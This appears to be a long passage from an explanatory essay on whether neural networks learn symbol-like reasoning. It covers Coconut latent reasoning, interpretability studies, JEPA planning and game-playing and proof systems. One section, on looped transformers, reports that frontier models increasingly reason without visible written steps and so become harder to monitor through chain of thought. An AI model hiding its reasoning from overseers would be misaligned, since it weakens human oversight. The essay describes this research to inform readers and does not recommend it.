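A transformer processes the text so far through its layers and produces an activity vector, called the hidden state, for the latest position. From this vector it computes a score for every word in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose a model is planning a route from London and has three candidates for the next town. Bath scores 2, Oxford 1.8 and York 0, which gives probabilities of 51%, 42% and 7%. The model picks one, say Bath, and uses the vector for "Bath" as its next input. That vector would be the same if Bath's probability had been 99%, so the input no longer shows that Oxford scored nearly as high.

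GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 words and word pieces, so each choice carries at most 16 bits, while its hidden state has at least 768 numbers. Some of the rest of the computation remains available, because later positions can use the activity at earlier ones, but each layer can use only the results of the layer below it. The chosen word is the only route from the top of the network back to the bottom, so the model has to express a finished result as a word before it can work on it further.

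Reasoning in words corrects small errors. If each step in a chain of vector steps makes any small inaccuracy 10% larger, the inaccuracy is 117 times its original size after 50 steps. With words, a hidden state that is slightly off still produces the right word, such as "Bath", so the next step starts from exactly the right input vector. But an error large enough to change the word makes the whole step wrong.

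Words also let the model reuse what it learned from text. People have written many worked solutions, and a written step resembles the model's training inputs, whereas a hidden state fed back as input does not. Written steps can also be checked and corrected one by one, which helps greatly in the proofs about parity.

### Training through the choice

Picking a word provides no useful gradient, so reinforcement learning uses the score-function estimator described earlier, which makes the words in rewarded chains of thought more likely.

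Suppose the model picks Oxford and its route turns out to be right, which earns a reward of 1. If the average reward is 0.4, this attempt did 0.6 better than average. The slope of the logarithm of Oxford's probability is 0.58 with respect to Oxford's score, −0.51 with respect to Bath's and −0.07 with respect to York's. Multiplying these slopes by 0.6 and adding the results to the scores raises Oxford's probability from 42% to 57%. In practice, training changes the weights that produce the scores, and by much smaller amounts.

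This gradient works but is crude, because every word in a successful chain gets the same credit, including the irrelevant ones. If the steps stayed vectors, backpropagation could calculate how each number in each step affected the answer. By LeCun's argument, this should be a large advantage.

### Coconut

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tried reasoning in vectors at Meta, where LeCun then worked. Their method is called Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". After the question, the model feeds each hidden state back in as the next input, without choosing a word. They call each of these vectors a continuous thought. After a fixed number of thoughts, the model switches back to words to give its answer.

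GPT-2 learns this gradually. It first trains on complete written solutions. Then one continuous thought replaces the first written step, two thoughts replace the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remain. For arithmetic problems, two thoughts replace each written step instead of one. Training scores only the remaining text, so nobody specifies what a thought should contain.

Hao and colleagues used GSM8K, the primary-school arithmetic problems from the previous tests, and two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA. They created ProsQA, the harder of the two, in which the model reads statements such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus" and has to say which of two categories something belongs to. Many chains of statements lead to dead ends. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of words and thoughts generated in brackets.

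| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 (25.0) | 98.8 (92.5) | 77.5 (49.4) |
| Trained on answers only | 16.5 (2.2) | 93.8 (3.0) | 76.7 (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1 (8.2) | 99.8 (9.0) | 97.0 (14.2) |
| Coconut, thoughts replaced by pauses | 24.1 (2.2) | 100.0 (3.0) | 96.6 (8.2) |
| Coconut, thoughts left out | 21.6 (2.3) | 99.9 (3.0) | 95.5 (8.2) |
| Coconut without gradual training | 14.4 (8.2) | 52.4 (9.0) | 76.1 (14.2) |

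On ProsQA, Coconut scored almost 20 points higher than written chains of thought while generating less than a third as many tokens. On GSM8K, which tests arithmetic, it scored nine points lower. The models were small, and much larger ones do far better on GSM8K.

The fourth and fifth rows show that nearly all of the gain on ProsQA came from removing the written steps gradually, and hardly any from the vectors. The model scored 96.6% with pauses in place of thoughts, and 95.5% with nothing in their place. A pause is a fixed token that gives the network an extra position to compute in but doesn't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on the logic puzzles. On arithmetic, however, thoughts improved accuracy by ten points over pauses, and accuracy rose steadily as the number of thoughts per step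 went from zero to two.

The last row is the hardest to square with LeCun's argument. In that row, the model used continuous thoughts from the start and trained only on questions and answers. Every step was differentiable, so backpropagation supplied a gradient through all of them. Yet the model did no better than one trained without any reasoning steps, and on ProntoQA it did far worse. It needed written solutions during training to learn to reason in continuous thoughts. This agrees with the proofs about parity, in which a gradient exists but barely depends on what the network should learn.

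### Whether one vector can hold several branches

Hao and colleagues also proposed that continuous thoughts might help by allowing breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time. They made the model switch to words early and measured how likely it was to name each category next. In one puzzle about someone called Alex, the most probable category after one thought was "lempus", at 0.33. After two thoughts it was "rorpus", at 0.87. "Rorpus" can be reached through "grimpus" but not through "lempus", so a model that had written "lempus" after the first step would have been on the wrong path.

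The route from London shows how a vector could do this. Each town gets its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. After one step, the thought could be the sum of the vectors for London, Bath, Oxford and York, divided by 2 to keep its length at 1. Its inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) is 0.5 with each of these towns and 0 with every other town. If the next step reaches Exeter from Bath and Leeds from Oxford, the model follows both roads at once, and the new thought contains six towns, each with an inner product of about 0.41. A written chain can also search broadly, but it has to name the towns one after another.

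*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) constructs a two-layer transformer that searches in this way, and calls the combined vector a superposition. The first layer links each connection to the two points it joins, and the second extends the search by one step. The paper also checks for this pattern in trained models. The thought at each step had clearly higher inner products with points the search could have reached by then than with other points, and the highest were with points at the edge of the search.

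As with Smolensky's matrices, the existence of a construction doesn't guarantee that training will find it. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses how a simplified two-layer transformer learns to tell which points in a graph can be reached. Under mild assumptions, a number measuring the strength of the model's local search stays bounded during training, so the model keeps several options open instead of committing to one. *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) derives from the training process the conditions that the original construction had assumed.

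### What happens when the thoughts are removed

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) tested whether trained Coconut models use their continuous thoughts by deleting the thoughts and checking whether the answers changed. The test used ProsQA, with GPT-2 and three versions of a newer model, SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. The predictions changed by at most 1.0%, so the models had learned to answer without using the continuous thoughts they produced.

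*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reached the same conclusion about ProsQA and explains why the evidence for tree search had looked convincing. Coconut models train on mixtures of thoughts and written steps until the last stage. A model trained this way will write a plausible next step if made to continue in words, and the probabilities of the possible steps look like a search tree. That doesn't mean the model needs the search to answer. The paper also cites concurrent work that partly supports the theory. It found that models trained from scratch to use continuous thoughts carry out a parallel search on ProsQA, but models that first learned language and then switched do not. It is unclear whether this holds for networks with more than two layers.

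On arithmetic, where the thoughts do improve accuracy, they look a lot like words. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* finds that they encode reasoning steps, which can be read by passing the thoughts through the model's normal word-scoring step. Hao and colleagues had seen the same in a word problem, where the first thought decoded to intermediate values of the calculation. I am wary of generalising from a few small models, but the thoughts look more like shorthand for a written solution than a new way of reasoning.

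Other methods tie the vectors more closely to words. Soft Thinking, described in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026), feeds back an average of the input vectors of all the candidate words, weighted by probability. In the route example, the next input would be 51% Bath, 42% Oxford and 7% York. CODI trains a model so that its hidden states at certain steps match those of a model that writes out its reasoning. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduces CODI and Coconut on models with up to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have.

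Shortening the reasoning may not require vectors. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) replaces written reasoning with abstract tokens, which are discrete but aren't words in any language, and argues that these can bring the same efficiency gains as vectors.

### More computation between words

Developers of frontier models have added vector computation while keeping written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth" in part of its network, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026). In this design, also called a looped transformer, the output of a block of layers goes back into the same block before the model picks a word.

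The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives a smaller example, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, so it computes like a 44-layer network but stores the weights of only 22 layers. Its developers found that two passes gave the best trade-off and that further passes barely helped. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses, from a remark by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, that Astra uses three or four passes.

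Looping adds computation before each word, as extra layers would, but the model can still write a full chain of thought. This supports Raschka, who disagrees with Kahn's claim that a looped model puts only its final answer into words. Pachocki said that OpenAI had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. Astra is therefore not a large-scale version of Coconut, and its success is weak evidence on whether models could reason without words.

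Raschka also notes that making an ordinary model bigger has a similar effect, since a bigger model can do more before it has to write anything down. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute estimates that Astra can solve mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve problems that would take 6 minutes. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, link this ability to pretraining, because models that predict text better also reason better without written steps.

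### Planning by minimising an energy

LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sets out his own programme, which doesn't start from language. It develops the idea of planning as reasoning from his 2019 interview. Its central concept is an energy, a function whose value is low when things fit together and high when they don't. Reasoning is then a search for the values that make the energy low.

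The world model he favours is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns an observation such as a video frame into a vector. A second network, the predictor, takes this vector and a possible action and predicts the vector of the next observation. During training, the energy is the distance between the predicted vector and the real one. Predicting vectors instead of pixels lets the encoder leave out unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

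This means the encoder can make every prediction perfect and keep the energy at zero by giving every observation the same vector, but the model then learns nothing. Designers have to prevent this explicitly, for example by adding a penalty when the vectors vary too little.

Once the model works, planning adjusts the actions and keeps the model's weights fixed. Suppose one number in the vector gives the position of a robot's gripper, which starts at 0.2 and has a goal of 1. The model predicts that each action a moves the gripper by 0.5a, and the energy is the squared distance from the goal after two actions. If both actions are 0, the energy is 0.64, and its slope with respect to each action is −0.8. One gradient descent step of size 1 sets both actions to 0.8, which moves the gripper to 1.

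Real problems are rarely this smooth. If the gripper must first move away from its goal to get around a wall, following the slope takes it straight into the wall. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a 2025 system that LeCun worked on, plans by trial and error instead of using gradients. It tries many random sequences of actions, keeps those with the lowest predicted energy, and samples new ones close to them. The search still uses a continuous representation trained by gradient descent.

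V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video, followed by about 62 hours of robot recordings. It then controlled robot arms in two laboratories where it had not been trained. It picked up an object and put it somewhere else in roughly 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. Choosing an action took about 16 seconds, while a rival model that generated video took about four minutes. This is good evidence for predicting vectors instead of pixels. But for these tasks people supplied pictures of the intermediate goals as well as the final one, so the problem had already been divided into steps for the model.

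LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to start AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs, which raised about a billion dollars in early 2026 to develop world models. He maintains that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. The disappointing results with Coconut aren't evidence against this view, since Coconut starts from a language model and learns its vectors from written solutions. The robot results don't test the original argument about logic, because moving a cup to match a picture requires no general rule like "all men are mortal" and no step in which a variable takes a new value.

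## What is found inside trained networks

A programmer names a program's variables, so they are easy to find. A trained network contains only weights and activity vectors, and its correct answers don't show whether any part of those vectors works as a variable. But researchers can read every number inside a network and change any of them while it runs, which gives them evidence on claim 3 that behavioural tests can't provide.

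### Reading a vector and changing it

The simplest method is probing. A researcher trains a small classifier, usually a weighted sum, to predict some property of the input from the network's activity vector. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the vector contains information about that property, but the network may not use it. Suppose one unit is 1 when a sentence's subject is plural, another is 1 when the sentence is in the past tense, and the output depends only on the first. A probe can predict the tense perfectly from the second unit, but changing that unit never changes the output.

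An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's internal activity. Researchers can switch off a component (ablation), add a chosen vector (steering), or replace part of the activity with what the network computed for a different input (patching). A probe measures only the correlation between a vector and a property, so researchers need an intervention to show that later layers use the information.

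In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that a language model produces at the full stop. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the separate network made no errors with any of the seven language models they studied. They point out that this doesn't show that the language model itself uses the information, because the separate network extracted it.

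Circuit tracing follows a computation through several steps. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* describes how to train a replacement model, which imitates parts of the original model with units called features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people can name. Researchers then calculate how strongly each feature contributes to others and to the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Because the replacement imitates the original imperfectly, they treat each traced circuit as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original. The method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from these successes.

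### Concepts as directions

In 2013, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues found that the word vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", came close to the vector for "queen". If each vector had two numbers, the first for royalty and the second for sex, with 1 for male and −1 for female, the result would be (1, 1) − (0, 1) + (0, −1) = (1, −1), a royal woman. Later studies raised doubts about such results, but the idea that directions in the vector space can represent concepts survived.

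The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activity vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are.

The weak form has good support. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), probes repeatedly find single directions for properties such as sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal. Moving activity along these directions reliably changes the model's behaviour, according to the paper, but it calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for language models.

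Days of the week are a clear exception, because language models arrange them in a circle. A single direction that ranked the days from Monday to Sunday would put those two days farthest apart, although Monday follows Sunday. On a circle, each day can be a seventh of a turn from the next, so "three days later" is the same rotation from any starting day. Even some of the standard examples of single directions may need more than one. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which refusal and truthfulness take up several dimensions.

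A direction also differs from a symbol because it can be active to different degrees. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that for entities and yes-or-no properties, the degree roughly reflects how strongly the input indicates the concept, or how relevant the concept is to predicting the next word.

### More concepts than units

Superposition means that a network represents more concepts than it has units. Suppose two units represent three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are a third of a turn apart. The next layer reads a concept by taking the inner product of the units' activity with that concept's direction and setting negative results to zero, as a ReLU does.

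When only the first concept is present, the activity is (1, 0). The inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, as they should be. When the first two concepts are present, the activity is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, because interference between the two concepts halves the reading for each. When all three are present, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0.

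Two units can therefore hold three concepts as long as the concepts rarely occur together. In larger spaces, the concepts' directions can be much closer to perpendicular, so they interfere less. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its number of neurons, even if the next layer can read them only by weighted sums. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, possibly because of superposition, so circuit tracing replaces neurons with features. In a symbolic program, storing one more symbol doesn't interfere with the others.

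### Binding vectors

Adding the vectors for "John", "hit" and "Mary" gives the same sum regardless of who hit whom. Language models can distinguish "John hit Mary" from "Mary hit John", so they must have some way to bind each name to its role.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short passages to study how a model keeps track of which facts belong to which entity. In one passage, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where Bob lives. They proposed that the model adds a tag vector to each name and each country. Alice and France get one matching pair of tags, Bob and Thailand get another, and the tags don't depend on which names or countries carry them. To answer, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches Bob's.

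They tested this on LLaMA-30B, an open language model. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to exchange the tags on the two countries. If the tags bind names to countries, the model should now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Its accuracy, measured against the original passage, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the tags on the names had the same effect, and exchanging both sets brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length barely changed accuracy.

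Simple addition works here because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each word. Smolensky designed tensor products for the harder problem of fitting a whole sentence into one vector.

The tags are fairly general. Feng and Steinhardt took tags from a task about coloured shapes and used them on passages with three names and three countries. Accuracy was 71% with the borrowed tags, compared with 88% with the passages' own tags and 33% for guessing. They found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of two families, but found a different mechanism in a question-answering task.

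However, the tags are not discrete. Blends of two tags often work as new tags, and when two tags are close together, the model confuses them and its accuracy falls to about 50%. Variable names in a program don't behave like this, since a computer is no more likely to confuse x1 with x2 than x with y.

Longer lists bring out the difference. With two or three pairs, the model seems to look up the answer by the pair's place in the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether this holds for longer lists, using pairs of inputs like these:

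| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Other input | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

They took the vector at the end of the other input, just before the model retrieves its answer, and patched it into the original. If the vector carries the position "second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it carries the name "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it points directly to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie".

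The models used all three. In a list of 20 groups, position controlled the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour, and the name and the direct pointer mattered more. When the answer fitted none of the three, it usually came from a group close to the indicated position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. By contrast, a computer using a memory address either retrieves the right item or doesn't, and it is just as precise in the middle of a list as at the ends.

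### Roles in a sentence

McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, tested whether trained networks had learned something like his tensor products without being designed to. They wrote an equation that combines word vectors with role vectors as Smolensky does, then applies one fixed linear transformation. They fitted the equation's parameters to approximate a network's own vectors, then replaced the originals with the equation's vectors and ran the rest of the network.

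At every layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the researchers replaced the vectors for the varying part of the input with vectors computed from an equation. The six tasks covered arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting a sentence. When the equation used roles specific to each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's. An equation that ignored order did worse on every task, so the method can't fit just any structure to any network. But the researchers had to propose the roles themselves, and they don't claim that the network uses their equation to compute its vectors.

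They also edited single parts. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the equation's vector for "polite" describing the object and added the one for "polite" describing the subject. The model then behaved as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the edits produced the intended change 90.3% of the time. To change a word's role, they also had to edit the vectors of later words, because the model spreads information about structure over many positions.

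A network could produce this result by storing "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as two unrelated concepts. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation without any examples of certain words in certain roles, then used it to predict the missing vectors. On every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, the predictions were much more accurate than they would be if the concepts were unrelated. The model's vector for a word in a role therefore depends systematically on the word and the role.

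### Variables and rules

Binding attaches items to roles, but a rule also has to apply to items it has never been used on. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this in Llama3-70B, another open model. Each prompt has two complete examples and one unfinished one, such as "dog cup dog, sun pen sun, key map". The rule here is ABA, so the next word is "key", whereas under ABB it would be "map". The researchers chose the tokens at random so that associations between words wouldn't help. The model was right 95% of the time.

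They found three stages, each carried out by a different set of attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another.

1. In early layers, heads at the third word of each example find the earlier word that matches it and pass on mainly that word's place. The resulting vector is similar for "dog" and "sun", because both repeat the first word. It works like the variable A.
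2. In middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt look back at the variables that completed the earlier examples and predict that the next item is A as well.
3. In later layers, heads find the word that stands for A in the unfinished example, which is "key".

The main test of the first two stages used a second prompt, "cup dog dog, pen sun sun, map key", which follows ABB. The word "dog" ends the first example in both prompts, but it is A in the first prompt and B in the second. Both prompts have the same correct answer, "key". When the researchers patched the activity of the relevant heads from the second prompt into the first, the model's scores shifted from "key" towards "map", which is what the ABB rule gives for the words in the first prompt. The patch can't simply have copied an answer, because "map" is not the correct answer to either prompt.

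Ablation showed that the model needs these heads. Removing the most important ones quickly brought the probability of the correct answer to zero, while removing less important heads from the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all were gone. The variables were not perfectly abstract, though, because the vectors for A also carried some information about which word A stood for. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model probably implements only an approximate version of the three stages.

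Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on similar sequences to find out when such variables appear (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*). They averaged the activity at the third token under each rule, then subtracted one average and added the other. The "flip rate" is how often this makes the network give the answer that the other rule requires.

| Training data | Flip rate |
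|---|---|
| 200 examples | about 0% |
| 100,000 examples or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary of 100 tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 100 tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| Vocabulary of 500 tokens or more, 2 rules | close to 100% |
| Every token can be A or B | 98% |
| Every token is always A or always B | about 0% |

The networks with 200 examples had failed to learn the task. Those with 100 tokens and two rules answered new sequences correctly despite the low flip rate, so they were using some other method, apparently one based on statistics of individual tokens. Their flip rate rose sharply after much longer training.

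The network's design mattered far less than the data. A plain network without attention also reached 100%, though it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer. This supports claim 4 with respect to architecture. Varied data pushed the networks to form variables, and the researchers had generated that data with an exact symbolic rule. Their transformers reproduced only the first of the three stages in Llama, and applied the rule to new words by a different method.

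### Two steps to Austin, and two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised the sentence or worked out the state first. In the circuit they traced, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

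The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The later step therefore works on whatever state the earlier step supplies, as a rule with a variable would. But some substitutes that were not US states had to be activated more strongly to change the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these fit less naturally into the circuit. A variable in a program accepts every value equally easily unless the programmer restricts it.

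The same model also used two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One path approximated the sum. Its features responded to a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and made answers near 92 more likely. The other path computed only the exact last digit. Its features responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and made answers ending in 5 more likely. Together, the two paths gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

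The model's explanation of its answer was the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the traced circuit did not work that way. The school method works for numbers of any length, while an estimate must be within about 5 of the true sum to pick out the correct ten.

Even so, the last-digit path is quite general. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model thus reuses a memorised table of single-digit sums, much as a program reuses a subroutine.

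### Learned symbols or approximations

Yang and colleagues think their results support the old claim that human-like reasoning needs some form of symbol processing, but not the claim that this processing has to be innate. On this reading, gradient descent builds symbols out of vectors, much as Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, that logic and grammar describe the problem a network has to solve, and that the network approximates the solution by means that aren't symbolic. They note that the circuits found so far are often brittle. One completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, but fails after small changes in syntax. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) similarly treats symbols as descriptions of the neural activity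 that does the thinking, not as its building blocks. Thomas McCoy and Taylor Webb, who helped find the symbol-like structures described above, also co-wrote the paper with Griffiths, so the two views don't come from separate groups of researchers.

McCoy and colleagues take a position in between, that networks come close to being symbol systems but fall slightly short. Their best evidence comes from the vectors at the full stops. The separate network correctly reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from the vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer, but 96% from the equation's imitations of those vectors. It had trained only on the original vectors, so it must have learned to rely on a structure that the equation reproduces more cleanly than the language model does. The departures from symbolic structure look like noise here, but elsewhere they may be useful, for instance by letting a network combine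 exact structure with similarity of meaning.

If a symbol has to be discrete and have no internal structure, none of these vectors is a symbol. For claim 3, it matters more whether the rest of the network treats them as symbols. An experiment could test this by training a network on data in which some words never fill a certain role, then putting those words in that role and repeating the interventions. If the role works as a variable, the interventions should succeed equally often for every word, however little it resembles the words that filled the role in training. If the network only approximates a variable, the interventions should succeed less often for words that resemble those less, and wrong answers should tend to be near misses, like those in the middle of long lists.

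McCoy and colleagues did not quite run this experiment when they predicted missing vectors. They withheld combinations from their equation, but the language model's training text presumably contained "scientist" as a subject many times. They suggest that networks may form structured vectors only for combinations they have encountered. For example, if "queen" had been missing from Mikolov's training text, nothing would have moved its vector to the position given by the sum. If they are right, a network could have well-structured vectors and still fail on a new combination, as the early networks did with "jump".

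Li and Webb came closer by testing networks with tokens that had appeared only as A in training but now appeared as B, and the reverse. Networks trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those trained on much larger vocabularies passed, so each reading may be right about some networks. The same test would be hard to run on a frontier model, because nobody can be sure that a common word never filled a given role in its training text.

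## How much symbolic machinery the successful systems contain

According to Claim 4, networks with little built-in structure can learn to do the work of symbols and logic. The systems that reason best provide evidence about this claim because their developers have described which parts they wrote by hand and which came from training. Some developers later removed hand-written parts, and the results show how much those parts had contributed.

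### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind repeatedly combined neural networks with symbolic search in its programs for board games. The first, AlphaGo, used tree search, which tries out sequences of moves before choosing one. Go has about 10^170 possible positions (*Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, Scientific American, 2025), too many for any search to cover. AlphaGo's networks made the search manageable by suggesting promising moves and estimating which side was winning.

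In the later programs, each try follows a sequence of moves to a new position and records the network's estimate for it, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Leaving out a constant, the search always picks the move with the highest value of

Q + P√N/(1 + n),

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability that the network gives it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves.

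Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B a probability of 0.2. After 16 tries, the search has tried A 15 times, with an average result of −0.2, and B once, with a result of 0.3. The formula gives 0 for A and 0.7 for B, so the search tries B next. If B's results stay good, the search might try it 720 times out of 800. Training then moves the network's probability for B from 0.2 towards 720/800, or 0.9.

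Gradient descent never has to differentiate the search because, as in EM-NeSy, the network is trained towards probabilities that a discrete procedure has revised. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Mounk, Hinton compares the search to the conscious, explicit reasoning a player uses to correct faulty intuitions.

| Program | What training produced | What people wrote | Result |
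|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Networks for choosing moves and judging positions, trained on human games and then on games against itself | Rules of Go, tree search, input features such as how close stones are to capture | Beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | One network, trained only on games against itself | Rules, tree search, symmetries of the board | Beat the AlphaGo of 2016 by 100–0 |
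| AlphaZero (2017) | The same, separately for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) | Rules, tree search | Slightly stronger than AlphaGo Zero at Go |
| MuZero (2019) | The same, plus a model that predicts the effects of moves | Tree search, and rules outside the search only | Slightly stronger than AlphaZero at Go, about equal at chess and shogi |

The programs did not need human knowledge of how to play well. AlphaGo Zero played far better without human games or hand-designed features, and according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero without using the symmetries of the Go board. Learned judgement also reduced the amount of search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program,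 examined 70 million. AlphaZero won their match without losing a game.

MuZero comes closest to what LeCun proposed. As *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains, it turns the board into a vector, then calculates the next vector from this one and a possible move. Inside the search, a continuous function replaces rules such as "bishops move diagonally". But MuZero learned that function from games run by an ordinary program, which supplied the legal moves at the start of each search and determined the winner, so MuZero still depended on symbolic rules for its training data.

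Every version of AlphaGo used tree search. When AlphaGo Zero's network played its first choice without searching, its Elo rating was 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. With a gap that large, the network alone should win about one game in 200,000 against it. Stockfish's developers have also kept the search, though they have replaced their hand-written formulas for judging positions with a neural network.

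A network can learn some of what search provides. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer that reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast online chess without searching during play. However, its training labels came from Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search, so its training still depended on search.

### Olympiad problems with and without formal logic

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) attempted geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires proofs. It combines a hand-written deduction engine, which applies rules of geometry until nothing new follows, with a language model that suggests additions to the diagram.

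Suppose a triangle has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine fails to find a proof, so the language model adds the midpoint D of side BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three matching sides, so the engine can deduce that the angles at B and C are equal.

On 30 Olympiad problems, the engine alone solved 14. It solved 18 with suggestions from hand-written rules of thumb and 25 with suggestions from the trained model. GPT-4 alone solved none. The trained model therefore made more useful suggestions than the hand-written rules, but the deductions were still symbolic. The training data also came from the symbolic engine, which the developers ran on random diagrams to generate about 100 million examples.

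AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, replaced the rules of geometry with Lean, a general language for formal proofs. Its network learned by trying to prove millions of statements, with a reward whenever Lean accepted a proof. *A Technical Analysis for AI/ML Practitioners* reports that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from 2024, including one that only five of 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. However, people had translated the problems into formal language beforehand, and some solutions took up to three days. Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, welcomed the two systems as a sign of where AI was heading.

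A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker, within the four and a half hours that contestants get, and people marked the answers. Google DeepMind had also given its model a collection of good solutions and some general advice, so people still contributed knowledge, but in words instead of formal rules.

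This is strong evidence for claim 4, because performance improved after the developers removed the formal logic. The comparison isn't clean, since the problems were different and the language models were newer and probably much larger. Neither company explained its training in detail, so proof checkers may have graded some of the work during training. Still, once trained, a system can evidently find and write difficult proofs without a symbolic component. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agree in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems both formally and informally.

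### What a proof checker contributes

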